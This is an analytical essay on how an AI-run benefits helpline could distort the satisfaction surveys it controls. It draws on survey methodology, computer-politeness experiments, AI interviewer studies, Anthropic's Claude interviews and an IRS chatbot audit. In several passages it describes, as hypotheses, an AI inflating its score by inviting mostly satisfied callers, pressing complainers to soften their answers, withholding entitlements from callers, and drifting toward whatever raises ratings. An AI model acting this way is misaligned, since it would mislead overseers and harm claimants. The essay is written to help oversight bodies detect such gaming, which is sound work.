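# Measuring public approval of an AI-run service when the AI controls the surveys

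## What a satisfaction survey measures and where the surveyed service can change the result

A satisfaction survey asks people who have used a service how well it served them and turns their answers into a figure, usually the percentage who call themselves satisfied. The British government guidance *Measuring success* requires digital services to collect four metrics, one of which is user satisfaction. *The order of questions in a survey on citizen satisfaction* (Van de Walle and Van Ryzin, 2011) describes public bodies using satisfaction figures to allocate budgets and hold managers accountable.

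Suppose an AI system runs a helpline for people who claim a disability benefit. It answers the calls, explains the rules and takes down the claims. After each call, it texts the caller a feedback form. Later it sorts the written comments and drafts the monthly report. An oversight body, such as an audit office or a committee of legislators, has to establish what share of the people who depend on the helpline are satisfied with it, and whether that share is rising or falling. Its only evidence is a figure produced by the helpline itself.

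A self-run survey is one that the service being judged designs, sends out or processes. In an independent survey, someone else controls the questions, the sample, the fieldwork and the analysis. Services ordinarily run their own surveys to find out what to fix. This becomes a problem when outsiders use the same results to judge the service.

Survey methodologists use a standard framework called total survey error to list what can go wrong in a survey. It treats every step between the original question and the published estimate as a possible source of error, meaning a difference between the value obtained and the true value. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) sets out a widely used version by the survey methodologist Robert Groves and co-authors, which has two branches. One covers the steps from the concept of satisfaction to a recorded answer, and the other covers the steps from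 the population to the group of people who replied. According to the review *Total survey error*, the framework organises the whole field, but most surveys never do the work needed to estimate its components. The margin of error published with a poll normally covers only sampling error, which comes from chance in who is selected.

### Deciding what to ask

Someone has to decide whether satisfaction refers to the phone call, the decision on the claim, or everything from the first call to the first payment. The British guidance *Measuring user satisfaction* uses the example of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. The online transaction ends when the claimant submits the form, but the claimant's experience of the service continues until the decision arrives. The guidance therefore requires services to ask about satisfaction at the end of the transaction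 and to find a way to ask again after the decision, for instance by email.

If a helpline surveys callers only in the minute after the call, it measures how the conversation went. A caller may give a courteous system top marks and then wait three months for a refusal. Even if every answer is sincere, the survey has not measured what the oversight body wanted to know. Methodologists call this a failure of validity, or specification error, and the timing of the survey alone can cause it.

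The wording and order of questions can cause measurement error, the gap between what a person thinks and the answer recorded. *Question order bias revisited* (Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 460 people who had received grants from a Danish government agency on behalf of charities and public organisations. The researchers chose these respondents as a hard test for order effects because they expected experienced professionals to have settled opinions. The study randomly assigned each person to rate the agency overall either before or after rating its specific services. Overall satisfaction was higher when the specific ratings came first. A large embezzlement scandal hit the agency during the survey, but question order affected the ratings more than the scandal did.

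Van de Walle and Van Ryzin had found the opposite among US citizens, who reported lower overall satisfaction when the specific questions came first. Thau and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what each survey asked about. Their own survey covered parts of a single service, so people may have carried their ratings of the parts over to the whole. The American survey listed separate services, and people may have contrasted their local government with those. In two experiments reported in *Priming and context effects in citizen satisfaction surveys* (Hjortskov, 2017), positively framed questions about the police affected later ratings of other local services, while questions about family life had little effect.

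So designers have no general rule for predicting which order will inflate a given service's score. An AI system that handles thousands of calls a day doesn't need one, because it can send out several versions of the form and keep the one that produces the highest score.

The survey also needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws respondents. Coverage error arises when people who matter are missing from that list. The British government made this mistake with its own websites by collecting ratings on a "Done" page, which users reached only after completing their transaction. *How good is your service?* (2015), a post on a government design blog, admits that this was "a good way to make our services look really good" and a terrible way to learn what needed improving. A comment under an earlier post, *Introducing done pages* (2013), had already accepted that the page would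 reach only "happy case" users. Neither post suggests that anyone intended to deceive. The 2015 change added prompts to the pages that announce a refusal or an error, and a feedback link to every page.

The helpline's survey would miss people who hung up in the queue, people the system could not understand, and people who never managed to call.

### Deciding whom to invite: a worked example

Even when the sampling frame is complete, the service can make some people less likely than others to be invited. Sen and colleagues call the result sampling bias, and its possible size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

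Suppose that 55% of the helpline's callers are satisfied. The system invites 80% of the satisfied callers and 30% of the dissatisfied ones to fill in the form. It could produce a similar split without knowing who is satisfied, by following a rule such as "send the form when the call ends with the problem solved". Both groups reply at the same rate, and everyone answers truthfully.

Out of every 1,000 callers, 550 are satisfied and 440 of them get the form. Of the 450 dissatisfied callers, 135 get it. Satisfied people therefore make up 440 of the 575 invited, or 76.5%, and since the reply rates are equal they make up the same share of the replies. The survey shows about 77% satisfaction without a single false answer. In general, if *p* is the true share, *a* the invitation rate for satisfied callers and *b* the rate for dissatisfied ones:

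reported share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. The same formula covers nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from invited people who don't. If the helpline invited every caller, and 40% of satisfied callers replied but only 15% of dissatisfied callers did, the survey result would again be 77%.

If 10,000 people reply, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235 / 10,000), or about 0.8 of a percentage point. The monthly report could give the result as "77%, plus or minus one point" and be more than 21 points too high. A million replies would reduce the margin to less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be too high by the same amount.

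Lyberg (2019) gives the general formula:

mean squared error = (sum of the biases)² + sum of the variances

The biases come from specification, the frame, measurement, nonresponse, data processing and modelling. A bigger sample shrinks the sampling variance but not the biases in the bracket. In the example, the squared bias is about 460 and the sampling variance about 0.2, in squared percentage points. Because the biases are summed before squaring, they can cancel or accumulate. In a survey by a disinterested pollster, some will probably raise the figure and others lower it. A service that controls every step can make them all raise it, and five biases of four points each, none large enough to cause a scandal, add up to twenty points.

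Even if the reported level of satisfaction is wrong, an oversight body can still rely on the trend, but only while the invitation rule stays fixed. If true satisfaction falls from 55% to 45% and the system cuts the share of dissatisfied callers it invites from 30% to 20%, the reported figure stays at 77%.

Anyone with the log of invitations could correct the estimate by weighting each reply by the inverse of that person's chance of getting the form, which recovers the 55%. No one could detect the selection from the 10,000 replies alone.

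### Collecting, coding and publishing the answers

The same person may answer a question differently by phone, on paper, on the web or to a chatbot, which methodologists call a mode effect. People may also give the answer that seems polite, which is known as social desirability bias. Both are risks if the AI that has just helped a caller with a claim then asks how well it did. Some callers may also worry that a bad rating could harm their claim. Opinion polls face a similar problem in places where it is risky to answer honestly.

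*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, rates the risk of AI interviewers as low when the AI only switches between text and voice, moderate when it translates or paraphrases, and high when it may write new questions or change the wording. The dangers it lists include an interviewer inadvertently signalling approval or disapproval through its tone. It also cites a randomised experiment with 1,200 participants in which follow-up questions from an AI drew out more specific and detailed answers. A helpline could ask such questions evenly, or it could press callers who complain until they soften their answers and accept praise without follow-up. The record of final answers would not show which it had done.

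Free-text comments then need sorting into categories, and mistakes at this stage are processing errors. Services use language models for this because reading thousands of comments is slow. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Rothschild and colleagues report one British study in which the best model came within a percentage point of human coders, and a German one in which only a model specially trained for the task did well enough. They also mention a comparison in which the model classified more social media posts as neutral than human readers did. A model with the same tendency would record some angry comments about a helpline as neutral, even if nobody had instructed it to.

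A model that labels single comments accurately can still lead to wrong conclusions about all of them together. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly that one group's texts contain more of something than another's. Even with the strongest models of the time, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and missed differences were more common than false ones. For the helpline, a missed difference would be a real rise in complaints that doesn't appear in the monthly report.

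These were accidents, but when the researchers deliberately sought a wrong answer by choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, they could hide 98.1% of the true differences and reverse the direction of 68.3%. They judge such manipulation virtually undetectable afterwards. An auditor who asks only for the prompt may also miss the choice of model, which can matter more. In an analysis of AI judges rating 141 safety test items, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variation in scores to which model did the judging and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

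After coding, analysts weight the replies, counting some more heavily to make up for under-represented groups. Bad weights cause adjustment error. In the example above, weighting by age or region would help only to the extent that satisfaction varied with age or region.

Small choices at publication can also change the result. The NHS's *Service Performance* page for a website that lists health service standards reports a July 2026 pop-up survey that asked visitors whether they had found what they were looking for. Fourteen answered yes, 3 "kind of", 14 no, and 6 that they were just browsing. The published completion rate is 45.2%, which equals 14 out of 31, so the calculation seems to exclude the visitors who were just browsing. Excluding them is defensible, but including them would lower the rate to 37.8%, and counting "kind of" as a success instead would raise it to 54.8%. The page does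 give the raw counts, so readers can recalculate the rate.

### Four kinds of control

The steps can be grouped by what the service controls. If it controls the design, it can set the definition of satisfaction, the wording and order of questions, the sampling frame and the timing. If it controls administration, it can decide who gets an invitation or a reminder and how interviews are conducted. If it controls processing, it can decide how responses are coded and weighted and which results are published. Apart from these steps, the service may also have control over the respondents' opinions themselves.

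Outsiders can check a questionnaire far more easily than the interviews, because anyone can read a short document before it goes out but nobody can read through thousands of individually adapted interviews. Rothschild and colleagues rank the risks of using AI in surveys on this basis. They call AI help with drafting questions "manageable", AI in data collection and analysis "high" risk, and a system that runs the whole chain "very high" risk, though such systems were still rare in spring 2026. Their ratings assume a researcher who wants the right answer, whereas the helpline also has a stake in the result.

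Let *T* be the share of callers who are truly satisfied and *S* the share that the survey reports, so that survey error is *S* minus *T*. Everything described so far works by moving *S* away from *T*. Control over opinion differs in kind from the other three because it changes *T* itself. Suppose the helpline tells each caller that most claims take longer than theirs, or never mentions an extra payment to which the caller is entitled, and the caller hangs up satisfied. An independent survey with a perfect frame and perfect questions would correctly record that caller as satisfied. Improving the survey therefore can't expose this influence, and an overseer would need other evidence, such as whether callers received the money due to them.

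Influence on opinion is often legitimate, which complicates the problem. Repairing a service raises satisfaction, and so may an honest explanation of why a claim takes eight weeks. Van Dooren and Rys (2019), in *Does Party Identification influence the Impact of Performance Information?*, note that governments often publish performance data in the expectation of raising satisfaction, with uncertain effect. Few people look up such data, but the helpline talks privately with every claimant who calls, shortly before asking for a rating.

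### When the score becomes the target

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate public programmes, proposed two laws, which he called pessimistic, that explain why pressure on a figure makes all this more likely. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples of the second effect, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. A helpline judged by its satisfaction score could similarly hurry difficult callers off the line.

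Campbell expected opinion surveys about local services to become less reliable too once they influenced decisions. He foresaw campaigns to make respondents answer in a particular way and efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing. He still thought such surveys would be useful if someone developed safeguards.

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) examines the British authorities' troubled experience after they adopted a new approach in 1971. Statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down, and according to *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen targets. Goodhart concluded, in a humorous aside at a 1975 conference in Sydney, that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for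 control. Satisfaction scores may track the quality of a service quite well while nothing depends on them, but that is weak evidence that they will still do so once contracts or budgets depend on them.

Campbell's cases involve people who knew what they were doing, but both laws can apply without anyone intending to mislead. The helpline's operator might, for example, let the system try small changes and keep those that raise the average rating. One change corrects a fault in how the system explains appeals, which takes weeks and raises the score by one point. Another delays the feedback form until the system has marked the caller's problem as solved, which takes almost no effort and raises the score by fifteen. The procedure keeps both, and it will find more changes like the second because they are easy to make and raise the score immediately. The resulting scores can mislead the oversight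 body even if no person or machine decided to mislead it. This effect is stronger when developers use people's ratings to train the AI model itself, because the ratings then influence what the system says in every call.

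## When the system asks people to rate it: computer experiments and Claude's interviews

The helpline's feedback form comes from the same system that has just handled the caller's claim. People flatter someone who asks them to rate his own work, so a waiter who asks how the meal was hears fewer complaints than a stranger running a survey outside the restaurant. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been testing whether people are polite to computers in the same way. If they are, a service that collects its own ratings will get higher ones than its quality warrants, even when it invites every user to respond and reports every answer.

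### A computer that asked about its own teaching

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, ran the best-known experiment and set out the full method with Youngme Moon and Paul Carney in 1999. Thirty Stanford students took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar repeated the experiment three decades later and describes the procedure step by step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023).

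Each student sat at a desktop computer that showed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and marked how much they already knew about each one. The experimenters said the computer was choosing facts to suit the student from a stock of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. After a 12-question multiple-choice test, the computer went through the answers and showed every student the same 8 as correct. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, stating that it had supplied useful facts and "performed extremely well", which made it clear that a polite rating would be a favorable one.

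The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". Ten of them answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The researchers had removed anything that might make the machine seem human, so it had no face or voice, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I".

Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on a different computer. Their answers also varied less, with an average spread of 2.0 compared with 2.5. The researchers predicted the narrower spread because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied being polite to the computer, so a survey can't correct for politeness by asking people whether they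 were polite.

Nass and his colleagues used results like these to build a theory called Computers Are Social Actors. They argued that people automatically respond socially to machines, whatever they know about computers, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. On this view, experience with computers should not weaken the effect.

Heyselaar tested that prediction in 2022 with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. After being taught by a computer, 74 of them rated it on the same machine and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7, and the spread of their answers was nearly the same, at 2.2 and 2.1.

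The replication is much stronger evidence than the original about how large the effect is on a plain desktop computer. The original test statistic implies a gap of about one and a half standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people), which is enormous for a change of room and comes from only 20 students. Heyselaar recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap one third that size. The replication could still have missed a smaller effect, because with groups of 74 and 58 the 95% margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way. Suppose that 55% of the helpline's callers would tell a neutral interviewer they were satisfied, and that opinions follow a bell curve. A courtesy bonus of 0.3 standard deviations would raise that figure to about 66%. The replication can't rule out a bonus of that size, which would matter to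 an oversight body.

Heyselaar favors the explanation that the result changed because computers became less novel. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote emails and documents, and a computer that commented on its own performance was strange and new. Heyselaar also cites related studies in which people responded socially to a navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This pattern is suggestive at best, since most people were hardly familiar with text chatbots in 2003.

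Another possibility is that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the machine next door would share their answers with the one that had taught them, they may have been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this idea. Between the two experiments, the same-computer score barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7, while the different-computer score rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If politeness had worn off, one might expect the same-computer score to have fallen instead. But the participants came from different countries and generations, and Heyselaar had to use a different model of computer, so comparing the levels proves little. A group answering on paper could have helped separate the explanations, but Heyselaar left it out because the original researchers had accepted that using paper might itself change people's answers.

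The connection theory implies that sending the helpline's feedback form from another phone number, or under another name, would do little good if callers believed the system would see their answers anyway.

Neither experiment settles what happens with conversational AI. A modern chatbot has most of the human cues that Nass's team removed: it calls itself "I", responds to what people say, and may have a voice. Heyselaar thinks the effect still occurs with new technology of this kind and will fade within a generation. If so, a chatbot's ratings would fall as users got used to it, even if the service stayed just as good.

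*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classifies users' tone towards the AI as blunt in 81.5% of them and polite in only 5.6%. This is some evidence that people have stopped bothering with manners towards AI. But people who give instructions bluntly may still be polite when the AI asks them to rate it, just as many customers who order curtly still tell the waiter that their coffee was fine.

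### AI interviewers that people rated

A proper test would ask users of one chatbot to rate it, and randomly assign whether the chatbot or someone else asks the question. No such experiment with a modern chatbot appears to have been published. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a small pilot that tested an AI phone interviewer on 104 members of a panel run by the American polling firm SSRS. In the second round of calls, 70 people picked up, 41 answered at least one question and 30 finished. The system randomly gave each person either a 123-question survey or a 46-question version. At the end, the AI asked how the experience had been, and 86% of those who finished said it was neutral or better. Ratings were similar for the long and short surveys.

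Several days later, a human interviewer phoned the same people and reached 24 of them. This time, those who had taken the short survey were far more likely to describe a positive experience than those who had taken the long one, and complaints about length came up only now that someone else was asking.

Politeness would produce this result, but so would early hang-ups. Only people who reached the end of the survey heard the AI's question, whereas the human also called people who had given up partway. Just 57% of those who started the long survey finished it, so the most irritated may have hung up before the AI asked that question. The follow-up had only 24 people, so the result could also be due to chance. If a helpline asks for ratings at the end of a call, both politeness and early hang-ups would raise its scores.

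Early exits also affected a larger experiment at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to an online survey without follow-up questions or to one of two versions in which a chatbot asked follow-ups. In an earlier preprint, Barari and colleagues (2025) report that 88 people dropped out of one chatbot group, compared with 43 in the group without follow-ups. Those who stayed rated the chatbot versions only slightly worse than the version without follow-ups. The researchers call these ratings "almost certainly biased in a positive direction", because the people with the worst experience had probably left.

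People can also rate an AI interview highly and still prefer not to do another. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI by voice, by typed chat, or in whichever way they preferred. Participants then filled in a standard questionnaire on the same subject and rated both. Those who finished found the AI polite, clear and impartial, and most said the conversation had captured their views much better than the questionnaire. Yet many said they would choose the questionnaire in future, especially those who had used typed chat.

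The results cover only 571 of the 1,039 participants. The researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews to the questionnaires because participants had to copy an identification number by hand. Others gave up, mostly people assigned to voice. Voice was harder to use, with 55.6% of voice users reporting no trouble giving answers, compared with 79.4% of chat users. No group spoke to a human interviewer, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have received higher or lower ratings.

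Wuttke and colleagues also ran into a problem that any AI-run service would face. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their fieldwork. When they tried it with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o, it lost focus and asked so many questions that interviews became far too long, so they went back to the older model. A helpline that upgrades its model between two monthly surveys has in effect replaced its interviewer, and the oversight body may mistake the effect of the upgrade for a change in public opinion.

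In a smaller study, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 66 people marked a scale with a human interviewer at one end and an AI interviewer at the other. The results were that 37.9% leaned towards the human end, 19.7% leaned towards the AI end, and the rest chose the midpoint. The researchers call the item ambiguous, so it is weak evidence of which interviewer people would prefer. The views of people who abandoned the interview are again unknown.

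### Why people who confess to a machine may still flatter it

A well-established argument for AI interviewers is that people answer sensitive questions, on subjects such as drug use and sexual behaviour, with less bias when no human interviewer is involved. Leybzon and colleagues cite research going back to the 1990s that found this. In their own follow-up calls, most people said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics like money and crime with the AI as with a person. However, in one of the older studies, 24% of people broke off an automated phone interview, compared with 2% with a human interviewer.

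People who are frank with a machine about themselves may be less frank about the machine. Admitting to drug use is embarrassing because another person might disapprove. With no person on the line, callers have less reason to hide it, and the machine has no stake in the answer. But when the machine asks how well it did, callers are judging their interviewer. They may still feel some courtesy towards it, or fear that a low rating will harm their claim. Someone could tell a helpline everything about their debts and still rate it more highly than it deserves.

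The distortion could also go the other way. Some people give a call-centre worker top marks because they don't want to get anyone into trouble, and they may not have that worry with software. An AI helpline would then score worse than an equally good human one. American hospital surveys adjust for differences between phone, postal and web answers, but that kind of adjustment first needs an experiment to measure the difference.

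Gallup has made more than half a million test calls in seven languages. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon think that AI interviewers may reduce people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers or simply agree, but that both habits may persist if the system sounds convincingly human.

### When an interview changes the opinion

An AI that asks callers why they are satisfied may also change how satisfied they feel. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), a team led from Ohio State University, tested this effect on political opinions in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. They randomly divided 2,243 US adults into five groups and asked them about legal status for undocumented immigrants and about tariffs. One group only picked answers on a seven-point scale. A second also explained its answers in response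 to a fixed written question. A third picked answers and then discussed them with an AI, a fourth talked to the AI before picking answers, and a fifth only talked to the AI.

People who talked to the AI first supported legal status more, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). Their views on tariffs showed no such shift. The immigration result is hard to interpret because no group answered a fixed open question before using the scale, and thinking the issue through in writing might have had the same effect without any AI. The AI-first group also saw an extra line asking them to sum up their thoughts now that they had discussed the issue.

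The researchers repeated the scale questions at the end of the survey to see who had changed their mind. People who had explained their answers to the AI were more likely to give a different answer the second time than people who had given no explanation, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. For people who had answered the fixed written question, the increases were 6 and 3 points. The changes tended slightly towards the extremes of the scale, by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a measure that can run from −3 to 3.

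The Ohio State University's democracy institute, IDEA, writes in its public summary, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), that the AI "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring". The data support a milder claim. The fixed question pushed immigration answers towards the extremes by 0.057, almost as much as the AI did, although the range of uncertainty around that 0.057 includes zero. Asking people to defend an opinion seems to unsettle it a little, and an AI that keeps asking unsettles more people's opinions.

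An auditor who read only this AI's instructions would not have known how it behaved in the interviews. The researchers had told it to stay neutral. About half of the interviews departed from its other instructions in some way, nearly always because the AI combined two questions into one when it had been told to ask one at a time. Another language model flagged the AI correcting people in about 6% of interviews and pushing back against their views in about 5%, though the researchers thought these figures were too high.

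### Agreeing with the answer the chatbot suggests

A chatbot can categorize comments during the survey, rather than afterward, by suggesting a category and asking the person to confirm it. This seems like a safeguard, since respondents know best what they meant. Barari and colleagues tested it in one of their chatbot groups. People described, in their own words, the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, their preferred news source and their job. The chatbot then suggested a category, which they could accept or reject.

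Depending on the question, respondents accepted 92% to 96% of the suggestions. Three human coders then sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question, and a majority of them agreed with only 61% to 91% of the chatbot's categories. Part of that gap may exist because respondents knew things that the coders could not. But the coders put 10% to 40% of answers under "None of the above", while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time. Many people apparently said yes to categories that did not fit, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

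The gap between respondents and coders was small on the easiest task. When the chatbot judged whether someone felt positive or negative about the economy, respondents accepted 96% of its suggestions and the coders 91%. For the reasons behind that feeling, the figures were 96% and 67%. A helpline using this method might therefore record the share of satisfied callers fairly well but badly misreport the others' complaints. The chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which is several generations old. Current models would probably suggest better categories, but they would not make people less inclined to agree.

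Asking a language model to summarise survey answers is riskier than asking it to label them one at a time. Austin and colleagues asked a model to list the main reasons people gave for their views and rate how common each one was. In one list, the model rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly common, though they appeared in 13.5% of the labelled answers, and the lack of a criminal record as moderately common, though it appeared in 48.6%. The model did well at labelling individual comments. In a human check of 300 labels, 4 were clearly wrong and 16 were doubtful. If the helpline's monthly report states that "many callers" praised the new menu, an oversight body should ask for the count.

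### Claude interviews Claude's users

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has combined many of these steps in one very large project. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan with human researchers, holds a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes and helps to analyse the transcripts. The company tested it by interviewing 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, recruiting them through websites where people do small tasks.

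In a short survey afterwards, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher on a scale of 1 to 7, and 49.6% gave the top mark. About 30 people in 1,250 were neutral or unhappy. Participants did not rate everything this highly. Only 65% of those in the general workforce group were satisfied with the role AI plays in their work. However, the raters had chosen to take part and had finished the interview, and the company that built the interviewer was conducting the survey, all of which favor high ratings. The interview may have been that pleasant, but without a comparison group, the effect of its quality can't be separated from those advantages.

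Anthropic lists several weaknesses of the pilot, including that people knew an AI was interviewing them about AI. It also compared what people said with records of what users do. In the interviews, 65% described their use of AI mainly as working together with it and 35% as handing tasks over. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The two groups differed, and users may rework the AI's output after the chat ends, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone answered dishonestly. The comparison does show how a service's logs can help check what people tell its interviewer.

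The main study followed in December 2025, and Anthropic published it in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company invited everyone with an account on Claude's website during one week, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took the interview, in 70 languages. The instructions published with the pilot were a little narrower, limiting the invitation, a pop-up message, to people with free or paid personal accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. In both cases, the sampling frame was Anthropic's own customer list, so the pop-up could not reach people who had never used Claude and was unlikely to reach those who had tried it and given up.

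The interviewer began by asking what the person would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on the hope behind the answer. It then asked whether AI had "ever taken a step towards that vision". It asked only later how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude chose the follow-up questions as it went along. Afterwards, other Claude-based programs sorted the answers into categories, and a small team of researchers analysed the results.

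The headline figure is that 81% of people said AI had taken a step towards their vision. In Anthropic's breakdown, Claude put 18.9% of people in a category called "AI hasn't delivered" and sorted the other 81% into six kinds of benefit, the largest being productivity at 32%. The list has no category for "partly" or "unclear", so Claude had to count someone who reported a little help and a lot of frustration as either having benefited or not. The question also sets a low bar, because a person could truthfully say that AI had once taken a step in the right direction and still be thoroughly dissatisfied with it.

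The margin of sampling error on the 81% is only about 0.3 of a percentage point, but coding errors could matter more. If Claude had coded one in five disappointed answers as positive and made no mistakes the other way, the true figure would be 76%. The results also depend on how a theme is defined. One of Anthropic's classifiers used only the answers to the question about concerns and recorded unreliability as a worry for 26.7% of people. Another searched the whole interview for the same theme and found it in 37%. Both figures are legitimate, but they give different impressions of how much users trust what AI tells them.

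The interviews contain plenty of criticism, which counts against the idea that people were too polite to speak up. On average, people raised 2.3 concerns, and only about 11% raised none. One American told the interviewer, a version of Claude, that Claude had encouraged a false view of their family. Anthropic rated 67% of people as positive about AI, compared with the 81% who said it had helped.

Anthropic states two main limitations. The participants were active users who had already found Claude worth keeping, and the interview asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic argues that the question order can't explain one of its central findings, that people who value a benefit of AI also tend to fear the matching harm. The strength of this link varies a good deal by topic, and Anthropic would expect an effect of the interview's structure to be more even. This is a reasonable defence of the link,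 but it doesn't apply to the 81% figure, which depends directly on who took part and how Claude sorted their answers.

Rothschild and colleagues' task force rates AI that runs a whole survey as a "very high" risk. The project is near the top of that scale, although people planned the interview and reviewed the results. Outsiders can check the pilot more thoroughly than the main study. Anthropic released all the pilot transcripts, with the participants' consent, so anyone can sort them again and compare the results. For the main study, it published selected quotations that readers can browse by region or concern, but nobody can recalculate a percentage from them.

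### A poll of Americans in the same months

While Claude was interviewing its users, Anthropic was paying for a conventional poll. Anthropic (2026) reports the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its panel and did the fieldwork between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The results are weighted by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and the national margin of sampling error is 0.6 of a percentage point. The survey is not fully independent, because Anthropic ran the project and reported the findings, but Anthropic did not control the panel or the fieldwork.

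In the survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution. The federal government got 20%, and independent experts got 43%.

The gap between the 15% and the 81% is not evidence of interviewer bias, in which people give Claude the answers they think it wants, because the figures come from different groups answering different questions. The 81% comes from Claude users around the world, and the 15% from Americans in general, many of whom rarely or never use AI. The questions differ even more. Someone can find AI very useful and still not want the companies that sell it to decide how society uses it.

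Worry about jobs allows a closer comparison because both studies covered it. In the Claude interviews, about 25% of people in North America raised jobs or the economy as a concern. In the Public Record, 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about job losses. Some of that difference comes from who was answering. In the Public Record, 54% of people who use AI at work every day were that worried, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. Much of the rest probably comes from the format. YouGov's respondents marked their worries on a list of 20 possible harms, whereas Claude's had to raise the subject themselves, and people nearly always tick more items than they would name unprompted. Any effect the interviewer had is mixed in with these differences. To isolate it, Anthropic would have to ask similar users the same question and randomly assign each one to Claude or an outside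 pollster.

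## Two government chatbots: the US tax agency and GOV.UK Chat

Anthropic's interviews had weaknesses, but the company kept the answers and studied them, which a public service may not do. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has a chatbot for people who owe tax or are late with a return. At the end of a session, the chatbot showed a two-question survey on whether the information had helped, followed by a thank-you message with the words, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When federal auditors asked for the results, IRS officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them.

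The auditors worked for the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog that oversees the IRS. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026) covers this chatbot and the live chat service that connects its users to IRS employees. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers on set topics and is not generative AI like Claude, so the case is not evidence of how people rate a conversational AI. It does show that a survey can look normal to the people taking it when nobody receives their answers. A legislator who tried the chatbot would have seen only the questions and the thank-you message.

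### What the IRS's own records could show

Even saved answers would have excluded users who moved on to a human employee, because the two questions appeared only when a session ended without a transfer. Those users entered live chat, which had offered no survey since September 2022. So people who had found the chatbot insufficient could rate neither the chatbot nor the employee. In April 2025, IRS technology officials said that a new live chat survey was coming but needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that must clear new federal surveys. Eight months later, the IRS had still not submitted it for approval.

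An overseer without ratings might use the service's operating statistics instead. TIGTA examined the reports for February 2023 to December 2024 and found them unreliable. The system was supposed to limit each employee to three chats at a time, but 193 records showed between 4 and 603. Technology officials thought employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the count until the software closed the chats after four hours. In April 2025 the IRS cut the limit to one chat, but its reports for that autumn showed some employees handling between 2 and 11.

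The auditors read transcripts for 40 employees whose records suggested overlapping chats and confirmed that 24 of them had worked on several at once, so the statistics had exaggerated a real practice. Half of those 24 had done so with at least one chat open in which the taxpayer had proved their identity and could discuss a personal account, which raises the risk of giving one person's tax details to another.

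The count of outcomes was wrong too. Employees were supposed to give every chat one code for how it ended, but the reports showed 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Some employees had closed chats without choosing a code, and others had chosen several. Managers knew the totals did not match but had not looked into why.

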